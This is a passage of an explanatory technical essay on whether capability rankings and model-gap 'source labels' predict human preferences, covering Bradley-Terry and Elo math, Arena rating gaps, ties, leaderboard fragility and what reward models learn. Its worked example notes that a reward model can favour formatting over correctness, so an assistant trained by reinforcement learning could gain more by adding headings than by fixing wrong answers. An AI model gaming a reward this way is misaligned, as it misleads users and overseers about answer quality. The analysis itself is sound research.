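# Do rankings of model capability predict which answers people and reward models prefer?

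## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI assistants are trained partly on preferences. A person or a program compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training shifts the assistant towards answers like it. Collecting these marks takes time and money. Since at least 2023, researchers have tried a shortcut in which they take one answer from a stronger language model and one from a weaker model, then mark the stronger model's answer as better without reading either. This shortcut is sound only to the extent that a model's general capability predicts which answers people prefer.

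In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) gave the same prompts to several sizes of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. One prompt asked what the model could tell the user about the moon. The version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) replied "What would you like to know?" The version with 7 billion replied that the moon is the Earth's only natural satellite and the fifth largest in the solar system, and added its Latin name. Both versions received the same example conversations, so only size differed. The researchers' labelling rule ranked larger models' answers above smaller models' answers, so the counter-question was labelled the better answer. Few people who read both answers would have chosen that label, and a filter on answer length later removed the pair.

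A model-gap pair is two answers to the same prompt, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. A source label depends only on which model wrote each answer. Kim and colleagues based their rule on earlier work by Askell and colleagues, which found that people somewhat prefer the answers of larger models. Kim and colleagues also concede that their assumptions were "often wrong" on individual pairs, because a model's output varies randomly between samples.

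Replacing human labels is attractive because it saves money. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of one human-labelled example at about 1.30 dollars, counting only annotators' pay. An example written by one model and labelled by another cost them between one and two cents. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives similar figures, with a human preference costing a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and a model's less than a cent. At Banerjee and colleagues' rates, 100,000 pairs would cost 130,000 dollars with human labels and 1,000 to 2,000 dollars with model labels. A source label adds nothing to the cost of producing the two answers.

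Using a model to label the answers already achieves most of that saving, so money alone is a weak reason to skip reading them. Kim and colleagues also wanted to avoid depending on proprietary models. Labelling models have faults too, and Lambert notes that they tend to favour long answers and text that resembles their own output. Pairing by model size has continued since 2023. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two openly documented model families from 2025, independently settled on pairs in which the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model supplied the answer marked as better and the 0.6-billion-parameter version supplied the other.

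### From a preference pair to a trained assistant

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. "Chosen" and "rejected" record only how the answers were labelled, so the chosen answer can be the worse one, even when a person did the labelling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that labellers make these judgements under instructions and time pressure, and that they may favour a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident answer that is wrong.

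An LLM judge is a language model prompted to compare or grade answers. Banerjee and colleagues had their labelling judge vote 32 times on every pair, shuffled the order of the answers between votes, and took the majority. On prompts that called for general help, about 92% of votes matched the majority. A consistent judge can still disagree with people, so the researchers also compared the separate judge that scored their final results with two of the paper's authors, on 50 comparisons per task. For general help, the two humans agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time. For summaries, the humans agreed with each other only 60% of the time, while the judge agreed with one of them 78% of the time and with the other 66%. Label agreement is the share of pairs on which a source label matches the verdict of a person, a judge or a checkable answer.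 Fifty comparisons is a small sample, but these figures give a sense of scale for label agreement and suggest that it is unlikely to reach 100%.

A reward model turns many such pairs into a scoring function. Developers usually start from a language model and fit it with an output that produces a single number, the score $r(x, y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. They then assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$:

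$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the chance is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the chance is 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13.

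Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the loss unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the loss therefore carries no information about whether an answer is good in absolute terms. A source label also enters the formula exactly as a careful reader's verdict does, because the formula has no term for where a label came from. A wrong label has the strongest effect on pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly by the widest margin, because the loss is steepest there.

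The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the assistant. Developers can also use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which does change the assistant, or run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the top-scoring answers. SFT trains a model to imitate given answers token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and doesn't use rejected answers.

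Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on the pairs themselves, with no separate reward model. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the assistant gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability in a frozen copy from before the training. The loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

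where $\beta$ controls how far the assistant may move from the copy. This is the reward-model loss again, with the change in an answer's log-probability standing in for its score. Only the gap between the two answers counts. Lambert notes that in practice the probability of both answers often drops, with the rejected one dropping further, so DPO does not necessarily make an assistant more likely to produce the chosen answer.

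### Three claims that people run together

The usual argument for source labels is that model A is more capable than model B, so its answers are better, and a reward model should therefore learn to treat them as better. This argument combines three separate claims. The average claim is that more capable models win more comparisons over many prompts. The pair claim is that the more capable model's answer to a given prompt is the better one. The training claim is that labels built on the pair claim produce good reward models.

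Suppose models A and B each answer 100 prompts and readers prefer A's answer on 60 of them. The average claim is true, and a ranking by votes would correctly put A above B, but a source label favoring A is wrong on the other 40 pairs. Any rating gap between two models converts into an expected win rate, and unless that rate is close to 100%, the pair claim fails regularly.

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each of their models with a common opponent, Alpaca-7B, on 80 questions, twice each with the order of the answers swapped. With the prompt that produced the moon answers, the 13-billion-parameter model won 17 of the 160 comparisons and the 7-billion-parameter model won 12. With a better prompt, the larger models again won more often, with 52 wins for the 7-billion model, 59 for the 13-billion and 77 for the 30-billion. But the smallest model with the better prompt also won more often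 than the 30-billion model with the ordinary prompt, 52 times to 39. A label based on size alone would have ranked those two in the wrong order, even on average.

Averages of graded quality can hide the same problem. The quality delta of a pair is the grade of the chosen answer minus the grade of the rejected one, and researchers usually report its mean over a dataset. If six of ten pairs have a delta of +3 and the other four have a delta of −1, the mean is +1.4 even though four of the ten labels are wrong.

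A method can use the average claim without the pair claim. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to learn from the votes of ordinary users whom a chat service shows two answers at once. It assumes that attentive users will favour the more powerful model more often, while careless users may pick either at random, and it uses that tendency to estimate how attentive each user is. The method keeps the users' own votes as labels, including an attentive user's vote for the weaker model's answer on some prompt.

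The training claim can fail even where the pair claim mostly holds. For example, a large model might always answer at length, with headings and lists, while a small model always answers in one plain paragraph. If the large model's answer is better in 95 pairs out of 100, a reward model can fit every source label, including the five wrong ones, by giving high scores to headings. A developer might then use that reward model for best-of-N on the large model's output. If all eight candidates have headings and one contains the correct calculation, the reward model has learned nothing that would pick it out.

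That example is invented, but the mechanism behind it is a known worry. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the source of the rejected answers determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) measured the strength of preference in each training pair by the gap between reward-model scores. The stronger the preference, the more consistently the label agreed with GPT-4's. But according to the same study, pairs with large gaps may contain simple patterns that teach a model features that don't generalize. If so, the pairs with the most reliable labels are not necessarily the best for training. The first reward model trained on source labels needed its own filters before it worked well, and Lambert's rule of thumb is that machine-made preferences in general are low in noise and high in bias.

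### Ranking models by capability and by votes

A capability ranking orders models without using people's opinions of their answers to ordinary requests. The crudest uses parameter count, which works best within a family of models that share a training recipe. The prompt experiment above shows how easily something else can outweigh parameter count. A benchmark average ranks models by their mean score on a set of tests, so it depends on which tests are included. A combined index fits results from many benchmarks onto a single scale, which makes it possible to compare models that have only some tests in common.

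A preference ranking orders models by how often their answers win comparisons. The best-known comes from Arena, a public website where people vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. A model can rise in a preference ranking while falling in a capability ranking. Lambert quotes the early Qwen developers, who found that direct preference optimization (DPO) improved their models' results in human preference evaluations but lowered their benchmark scores. The Olmo 3 team chose a version of its model with higher mathematics, coding and reasoning scores over the versions that LLM judges rated best on chat.

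The distinction matters because many papers call a model "stronger" on the basis of votes. Using an Arena rating to predict Arena votes is partly circular because the rating summarizes earlier votes. Such a test can show whether old votes predict new ones on different prompts, but it can't show that capability predicts preference. *Dr. SoW* (2024), a method for cutting the cost of human annotation, is an in-between case. It pairs strong and weak models from the Mistral and Llama families, where "strong" means better aligned with human preferences according to ArenaHard, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers. ArenaHard belongs with the preference rankings even though no person votes in it.

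### What counts as a better answer

Quality means correctness when an answer can be checked, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests, and a careful human reader's judgment when it can't. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a sensible procedure for making that judgment. Annotators saw the prompt, a reference answer and two responses, without model names or automatic scores. They put correctness first and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the responses were otherwise equal. They could also declare a tie or reject both. Kim and colleagues gave their raters similar instructions, including a warning that a longer answer is not necessarily better.

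Length, headings, lists, bold text and tone are style features, meaning they can change while the content stays the same. Much of the dispute over source labels is about whether readers and reward models respond to these features or to the content. Still, a definition of quality should allow style to count. Lambert gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. Another acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single run-through and rest. The practical advice is much the same, but the warmer reply is arguably better because of how it is phrased.

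Some prompts have no correct answer. Lambert asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, printed both, and left the reader to decide which was better. A source label would instead mark the higher-ranked model's poem as better. On a prompt like this, label agreement can only mean the share of readers who prefer the poem marked as better.

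## What a rating gap between two models says about a single pair of answers

Arena, called Chatbot Arena when most of the studies below drew on it, publishes a rating for every model. The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, here with one score per AI model covering all its answers. Arena fits the scores to the recorded votes, then stretches them onto the Elo scale, which is familiar from chess. On that scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

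$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

When the gap $R_A - R_B$ is 100 points, the Elo formula predicts that model A's answer wins a vote with probability $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25}) \approx 0.64$. If we treat each vote as the truth about its pair, the source label, which marks the higher-rated model's answer as better, is wrong 36% of the time.

| Rating gap | Expected share for the higher-rated model | Wrong source labels per 1,000 pairs |
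|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 429 |
| 100 | 64% | 360 |
| 200 | 76% | 240 |
| 400 | 91% | 91 |

By the formula, a developer would need a gap of 382 points for an error rate of 10%, 512 for 5%, and 798 for 1%. Gaps that look large on a leaderboard are often much smaller. In the votes that Arena released in July 2023, GPT-4 had a rating of 1,189 and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, had 1,040. With that 149-point gap, GPT-4 would get about 70% of the votes.

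The multiplier of 400 applies to scores fitted in powers of ten. Scores fitted with the exponential function, as in the reward-model formula, need a multiplier of 174. If someone multiplies those scores by 400 anyway, a 100-point gap means the higher-rated model is expected to win only 56% of the time.

The table also shows the upper limit on how well capability rankings can predict votes. A benchmark lead doesn't convert directly into a share of votes. For any two models, a source label always picks the same one, so at best it picks the model that wins more often. If voters prefer A to B 64% of the time, source labels for those two models can match at most 64% of the votes, however good the benchmark is.

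### Ties and careless votes

Arena's voters can pick a winner, "tie" or "tie (both bad)". The rating formula allows only wins and losses, so Arena counts a vote for a winner as two matches with the same result, and a tie as one win and one loss (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*). An expected share of 64% is therefore the share of wins plus half the share of ties.

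Suppose that two models are 100 rating points apart and 30% of the votes between them are ties. The stronger model then wins 49% of the votes and loses 21%. A source label favoring the stronger model contradicts that 21%, which is fewer than the table suggests, but on another 30% of pairs it records a preference where the voter had none. Among decided votes, the label is right 70% of the time.

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, use a model that gives ties their own probability. It subtracts a tie coefficient $\eta$ from the winner's lead:

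$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B - \eta), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\theta_B - \theta_A - \eta)$$

The remaining probability is the probability of a tie. With a score difference of 0.58 (equal to 100 Elo points) and $\eta = 0.5$, A wins 52% of comparisons, B wins 25%, and 23% are ties.

Bradley-Terry scores measure only relative quality, so predicting "both bad" votes takes a further step. Frick and colleagues add an imaginary bad model with a score of zero. The chance of a "both bad" vote is then $1/(1 + e^{\beta_A} + e^{\beta_B})$, where the $\beta$s are the two models' scores. Two models with scores of 0 would get this vote a third of the time, and two models with scores of 2 about 6% of the time. A source label on such a pair still marks one of the bad answers as chosen.

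Voters also make mistakes. If they chose the answer a careful reader would reject 20% of the time, regardless of which models were being compared, a vote share of 64% would correspond to about 73% of careful verdicts, because these mistakes pull every result towards 50%. The table would then overstate the label's error rate. A bias that voters share can make the table understate it. If voters reward length for its own sake and the stronger model writes longer answers, some of its 64% comes from length rather than quality.

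### The same gap on different prompts

A single rating averages over everything people ask. If model A is rated 100 points above model B, it wins about 64% of votes overall. It could win 64% on every kind of prompt, or 50% on half the prompts (a gap of zero) and 78% on the other half (a gap of about 220 points). It could lose most votes on some prompts, since winning 40% on a quarter of all prompts and 72% on the rest also averages to 64%.

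Source labels are wrong 36% of the time overall in all of these cases, but the errors are spread differently across prompts. With the 50/78 split, the labels are wrong 50% of the time on half the prompts and 22% of the time on the other half. A developer who could tell the two kinds of prompt apart could drop the first kind and reduce the error rate to 22%.

Real votes must fall somewhere between two extremes that would each give A a 64% win rate. At one extreme, every reader prefers A's answer on 64% of the prompts and B's on the other 36%, so one careful reading of each pair would correct every wrong label. At the other, readers split 64 to 36 on every pair, so reading the answers wouldn't help predict the next vote, and a "wrong" label is one on which reasonable people disagree.

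Measuring the variation by counting votes is slow. Frick and colleagues give the example of SQL, a language for querying databases. SQL requests make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts, and a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so a ranking for SQL alone would require around a million votes in total. Instead, they trained a language model to predict the ranking, using up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models. It takes a prompt, without any answers, and outputs a Bradley-Terry score for each AI model instead of text.

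The predicted rankings vary considerably by topic. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, ranks substantially above a May 2024 version of GPT-4o on arithmetic but substantially below it on writing a suspenseful horror story. The larger o1 is essentially level with the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini on some creative tasks, but the gap is wider on mathematics.

These are a trained model's predictions, so they need to be checked against new votes. Frick and colleagues built routers that send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score for it, and entered them on Arena as if they were ordinary models. All four sizes of router beat the best single model available to them. The best router scored 1,389 points against that model's 1,364, a lead that corresponds to about 54% of the votes in a direct contest under the Elo formula. The variation by prompt is therefore real, but choosing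 a model for each prompt added only a modest number of wins at the very top of the ranking.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Bradley-Terry gives each model a single score. If A scores above B and B above C, Bradley-Terry has to predict that A beats C more often than A beats B, but votes don't have to follow this pattern.

Suppose readers compare three models on three equally common kinds of prompt. They rank the models A, B, C on mathematics, B, C, A on code, and C, A, B on stories. A then beats B on mathematics and stories, B beats C on mathematics and code, and C beats A on code and stories, so the winner of each pairing is preferred on 67% of prompts. With equal numbers of votes for each pairing, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three models the same score and predicts a 50% win rate in every pairing. A developer who inferred from the first two pairings that A beats C, and labelled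 A's answers as better than C's, would get two thirds of those labels wrong.

Other ways of scoring models have the same problem. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies such cycles in LLM judges' verdicts and compares Bradley-Terry scores with a simpler measure, the win rate against one fixed baseline model. In the example above, the order this measure gives changes with the baseline. With A as the baseline, C scores 67% and B scores 33%, so C ranks above B even though B wins two thirds of their direct comparisons.

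Cycles among readers of a single prompt would also break a result that Frick and colleagues rely on for routing. They prove that the router with the highest win rate against a given set of opponents also has the highest Bradley-Terry score, but the proof requires the Bradley-Terry model to hold on every prompt. The invented example meets that condition because readers have a consistent order within each kind of prompt, so separate rankings for mathematics, code and stories would describe their preferences perfectly. Separate rankings wouldn't help if readers of a single prompt produced a cycle.

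Source labels can be unreliable when the rating gap between two models is inferred indirectly. Arena's ratings for the two may rest largely on votes against other models. Counting only the votes between the two models avoids having to assume that those other results predict which one people prefer.

### Why rankings can agree when single verdicts don't

Machine translation researchers have faced a similar problem for years when testing automatic metrics against human scores. At the system level, they average over a whole test set, so each translation program gets one score. At the segment level, they look at single sentences or paragraphs. BLEU is a metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that, for translation into English, BLEU's correlation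 with human scores was above 0.9 at the system level and below 0.5 at the segment level. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), which used more detailed expert ratings as the standard, also found that correlations were generally much lower at the segment level.

Better metrics haven't removed the difference between system-level and segment-level results. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared dozens of metrics and LLM judges on deliberately difficult texts. GPT-4.1 was in the top group on systems (0.849) but scored 0.489 on segments. YiSi-1, an older metric that compares word meanings with those in a reference translation, scored lower on systems (0.791) but higher on segments (0.558).

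The two columns use different scales, so the fall from 0.849 to 0.489 is not a loss of 36 percentage points of accuracy. The system-level figure is soft pairwise accuracy, defined in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation* (2024), which compares how confidently two systems can be separated using the metric's scores and using human scores. The segment-level figure compares translations of the same source text and adjusts for ties. But GPT-4.1 beats YiSi-1 on one scale and loses to it on the other, so a metric that is better at ranking systems is not necessarily better at ranking single translations.

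A ranking can be reliable even when single votes often contradict it, mostly because it averages many votes. Suppose model A's answer beats model B's on 57% of prompts, a gap of 50 rating points. A vote on one prompt then favors B 43% of the time. Over 100 independent votes, A comes out ahead about nine times in ten. Over 1,000 votes, A's expected total is 70 votes above an even split, with a standard deviation of about 16, so B comes out ahead less than once in 100,000 repetitions. The ranking is then practically certain, but source labels, which mark the stronger model's answer as better, are still wrong on 43% of prompts.

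Averaging cancels errors only when they fall in both directions. If a judge favours long answers, a model that writes at length gains on every prompt, and averaging over a thousand prompts does not remove that advantage. Near-perfect agreement between a judge's ranking and a human ranking suggests that the judge's biases are small, unrelated to the order of the models, or shared by the human voters.

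Two rankings can also agree closely because the models are easy to tell apart. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that popular automatic rankings reach a rank correlation of about 0.95 with Chatbot Arena. They ranked 18 models with various judges and prompt sets, then measured agreement with Arena again using only pairs of models with similar Arena ratings. Their measure was Kendall's tau, which, ignoring ties, is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Agreement fell sharply for almost every judge, even though they had already excluded pairs with overlapping Arena confidence intervals, leaving only pairs that human voters could separate. With GPT-4o judging answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, tau was 25 percentage points lower for models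 about 40 Arena rating points apart.

Gao and colleagues also ranked the judges twice, by their accuracy on single pairs of answers and by the quality of the model rankings they produced. The two rankings of judges differed substantially, even when both used the same prompts, models and human votes.

### How stable the ratings are

Arena estimates the uncertainty in its ratings by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of votes at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, refits the scores, and does this many times. The range that contains 95% of a model's refitted scores is its confidence interval. *Copilot Arena* (2025), which ranks models by programmers' choices between code suggestions, uses such intervals to decide which models share a rank, and this divides its leaderboard into several tiers.

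Uncertainty in the rating gap matters little for source labels. If the gap between two models is 100 points, give or take 10, the expected win rate is between 63% and 65%. The confidence interval describes how well we know the average. Even if it shrank almost to nothing, the outcome on a single prompt would be just as unpredictable.

The exact order at the top is much more fragile. Huang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leading model. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough. Two preview versions of GPT-4 held first and second place, and in the two votes, one of these versions lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 to review both votes, and it judged them atypical of what users prefer.

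The MT-bench ranking was harder to change, and Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes to do it. They think this is probably because MT-bench uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, although it also has only six models.

This search looks for the worst case, and random changes affect the ranking far less. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also tried reversing votes and found that three well-chosen reversals changed the top model in the same Chatbot Arena data. Up to 30 random changes barely moved the overall ranking. Making a model overtake its neighbour by more than the confidence intervals allow took about 13 times as many changes on average.

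This fragility also appears in rankings based on game results rather than opinions about chatbots. Huang and colleagues ran the same check on 109,892 basketball games and could swap the top two teams by removing 17 games. Such sensitivity goes with small score gaps. Two models that trade places after the loss of two votes have nearly equal ratings, so a source label between them would have been right about half the time, whichever model ranked higher. Removing a few votes would not reverse a 400-point gap.

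Selective publication is harder to dismiss, because it can change the size of a rating gap as well as the order of the models. Huang and colleagues point to earlier work on private testing, in which large developers try several versions of a model on Arena and report the best performer. Some of that version's lead may be luck, so its answers may win less often in future than its published rating predicts.

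### Judging a ranking by its forecasts

One way to test a ranking is to see how well it predicts votes that were not used to produce it. An early analysis, published in 2024, did this with the 33,000 votes among 20 models that Arena had released in July 2023, setting aside 3,300 of them as a test. Of those, 2,367 were not ties, and the model with the higher Bradley-Terry score won 74.1% of them. Across all the test pairs, a source label would therefore have matched the voter on 53.3%, contradicted the voter on just under 19%, and picked a winner for the 28% that were ties.

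GPT-4 was widely considered the strongest model by a long way at the time, and it won 85.1% of its 355 decided votes in the test set. Labeling GPT-4's answer as the better one in each of those pairs would still have contradicted the voter about one time in seven.

The same analysis included a small neural network trained to predict the winner. Given only the names of the two models, it was right on 75.0% of the decided votes, and adding the prompt raised this to 76.2%. That gain is hard to distinguish from luck on 2,367 votes. The network also had only about 110 training votes per pair of models.

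Frick and colleagues found a much larger benefit from taking the prompt into account. They tested on 41,507 held-out votes among 34 models and measured the average log loss, which reward-model training also minimises. Replacing a constant guess with Arena's average ranking reduced the loss, and replacing that ranking with their prompt-specific scores reduced it by several times as much.

More data is one likely reason for the difference, and the choice of measure is another. In the 50/78 example, a constant guess of 50% has a log loss of 0.693. A forecaster who knows only that A wins 64% of votes overall gets 0.653. One who also knows which prompts are even and which favour A gets 0.610, slightly more than doubling the improvement. But both forecasters are right 64% of the time, because both would name A on every prompt that has a likelier winner. Knowing the prompt can correct a source label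 only if the order of the two models reverses on some prompts. Otherwise, it can only identify the pairs on which the label is close to a guess.

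## What a reward model learns when answers are labelled by which model wrote them

Source labels depend only on which model wrote an answer, so a reward model trained on them can lower its loss only by telling the two models' answers apart. If the stronger model is correct more often, correctness helps the reward model do this. Any other feature that is more common in one model's answers also helps, such as headings, greater length or a particular phrase.

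### The score that fits source labels best

For a prompt $x$, let $p_s(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the strong model writes answer $y$, and $p_w(y \mid x)$ the probability that the weak model does.

Now take a model-gap pair with answers $a$ and $b$, and hide its source label. Either the strong model wrote $a$ and the weak model wrote $b$, which has probability $p_s(a)\,p_w(b)$, or they wrote them the other way round, which has probability $p_s(b)\,p_w(a)$. (The prompt is left out to keep the formulas short.) The chance that the hidden label marks $a$ as chosen is

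$$q = \frac{p_s(a)\,p_w(b)}{p_s(a)\,p_w(b) + p_s(b)\,p_w(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_s(a)}{p_w(a)} - \log\frac{p_s(b)}{p_w(b)}\right)$$

The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $p_s(a)\,p_w(b)$.

The reward model predicts this chance as $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta = r(a) - r(b)$. Its average loss on the pair is $-q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = q$. In the notation of *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), the difference between the scores should equal the log odds that $a$ is the chosen answer. One score achieves this for every pair at once:

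$$r(x, y) = \log p_s(y \mid x) - \log p_w(y \mid x) + c(x)$$

Here $c(x)$ is the arbitrary constant that the loss ignores, and it can differ from prompt to prompt.

For example, if $c$ is zero, an answer scores $\log 3 = 1.10$ when the strong model writes it three times as often as the weak model does, and −1.10 when the weak model writes it three times as often as the strong one. An answer that both models write equally often scores zero, however good or bad it is.

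This result assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to represent any score, and two models that could each have written any of the answers, so real reward models only approximate it. The result implies that source labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which human votes often don't. A good fit to source labels is therefore no evidence that the labels reflect quality.

Statisticians have used this result since at least 2010, when Gutmann and Hyvärinen, in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, trained a classifier to distinguish real data from artificial noise in order to estimate the distribution of the real data. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022) gives the general form: if a logistic classifier is trained to separate samples of $p$ from samples of $q$, then with enough data its best output is $\log p - \log q$, even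 though it is never given either density. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (2018) covers the case where one real output is compared with $K$ noise samples for the same input, and proves that the method works for any $K$ of at least one. With $K = 1$, this is the reward-model loss, and the weak model's answers are the noise.

### When the difference between two models is a preference

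Learning the difference between two models is useful if that difference consists of what people want. Suppose developers made the strong model by tuning the weak one to earn a high reward $r^*$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the weak model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that, if such tuning works ideally, the two models' probabilities satisfy

$$\log p_s(y \mid x) - \log p_w(y \mid x) = \frac{r^*(x, y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

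where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The left-hand side is the score that best fits source labels. Source labels for these two models would therefore teach a reward model the same reward that guided the tuning, divided by $\beta$, along with any faults it had. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, build a training method on this identity. Two models that differ in size or training data come with no such guarantee.

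*Dr. SoW* gives an idea of how well this score works, because it uses $\log p_s - \log p_w$ directly as a reward. It computes the score from the two models' probabilities and trains no reward model. It tests 221 combinations of models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with human-verified labels. When the two models had similar ArenaHard scores, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, and it rose as the gap between their scores widened.

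The kind of difference between the two models also mattered. A reward model trained to prefer a preference-tuned Mistral model's answers over those of its SFT predecessor reached 77% overall, with 92% on ordinary chat and 61% on difficult chat. One trained to prefer the SFT model's answers over those of the untuned base model reached 67% overall and only 53% on safety. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama model was an exception to the general trend. The researchers suspect that its high ArenaHard score came from heavier supervised fine-tuning rather than closer alignment with human preferences.

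Some of the models had gone through several rounds of DPO, each starting from the previous round's model. Comparing such a model with the original base model gave better results on RewardBench than comparing it with its immediate predecessor, even though, by the formula above, the comparison with the predecessor should recover the reward. A wide gap between the two models apparently helped more than an exact match to the theory.

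These figures measure how well the log-ratio agrees with human-verified labels on answers that mostly came from other models. They suggest that the difference between two models can contain either a lot of information about quality or very little. They don't show how closely a trained reward model would approach the log-ratio.

### An example with correctness and formatting

Suppose a strong model answers correctly 80% of the time and formats 90% of its answers with headings and lists. A weak model answers correctly 60% of the time and formats 30% of its answers. Each model's formatted answers are as likely to be correct as its plain ones.

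The log-ratio then splits into separate weights for correctness and formatting. The strong model writes correct answers $0.8/0.6 = 4/3$ times as often as the weak model, and wrong answers $0.2/0.4 = 1/2$ as often. Being correct therefore multiplies the ratio by $8/3$ and adds $\log(8/3) = 0.98$ to the score. The strong model writes formatted answers $0.9/0.3 = 3$ times as often as the weak model, and plain answers $0.1/0.7 = 1/7$ as often, so formatting multiplies the ratio by $21$ and adds $\log 21 = 3.04$.

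With the score of a plain wrong answer set to 0, a plain correct answer scores 0.98, a formatted wrong answer 3.04, and a formatted correct answer 4.03. The reward model therefore scores a formatted wrong answer about two points above a plain correct one. This matches the labels, because when a pair contains one of each, the strong model wrote the formatted wrong answer 89% of the time.

A feature's weight depends only on how the two models' rates of using it compare, not on how much it matters to readers or how common it is overall. If the strong model used a stock phrase in 2% of its answers and the weak model used it in 0.1%, the phrase would add 3.0 points, about as much as formatting. If both models invented sources equally often, an invented source would not lower an answer's score.

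Developers usually check a reward model on pairs that they kept out of training. Here is how three rewards would do on such pairs, counting a tie between two scores as half right:

| Reward | Agreement with held-out source labels | Picks the correct answer when only one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit to source labels | 83% | 81% |
| Formatting only | 80% | 64% |
| Correctness only | 60% | 100% |

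A reward for correctness alone never prefers a wrong answer to a correct one, but it agrees least with the source labels. In 56% of pairs, both answers are correct or both are wrong, so this reward scores them equally and can match the label only by chance. Only the strong model is correct in 32% of pairs, and only the weak model in 12%. Because the source label always favors the strong model, it is right in 73% of the pairs with exactly one correct answer.

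No reward can agree with the source labels more than 83% of the time. *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) derives an upper limit on this kind of ranking accuracy, and a score that orders items by the ratio of the two densities reaches it. A developer who picks the reward model with the highest accuracy on held-out source labels will therefore tend to pick the one that best detects which model wrote an answer. A reward model that ignored correctness would score only three percentage points lower on the same check.

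Stopping training early doesn't fix the balance between formatting and correctness. If all answers start with equal scores, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the two models' rates. That difference is 60 percentage points for formatting and 20 for correctness, so formatting has three times the weight of correctness after the first step and about three times at the end of training.

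Some results in the table favor source labels. When only one answer is correct, the trained reward picks it 81% of the time, compared with 73% accuracy for the labels it was trained on. When two answers have the same formatting, it always scores the correct one higher.

The harm from the formatting weight therefore depends on which answers the reward model scores later. Suppose a developer samples two answers from the strong model, and only one is correct. The reward model picks the wrong one only if the correct answer is plain and the wrong answer is formatted, which happens 9% of the time. For a model that formats half its answers, with formatting equally independent, the error rate is 25%. Reinforcement learning is riskier because the assistant can change how it answers in response to the score. Adding headings to a plain answer raises the score three times as much as correcting a wrong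 one, and is usually easier.

### Random errors and errors that follow style

In this example, source labels are wrong on 27% of the pairs in which exactly one answer is correct. A careless reader's labels could be wrong just as often but harm the reward model much less. One such reader ignores formatting, picks the correct answer in 73% of these pairs, and picks at random in all other pairs. A reward model trained on this reader's labels learns the same weight for correctness as before, 0.98, but zero weight for formatting, so it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

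The two sets of labels have the same error rate, but the errors fall on different pairs:

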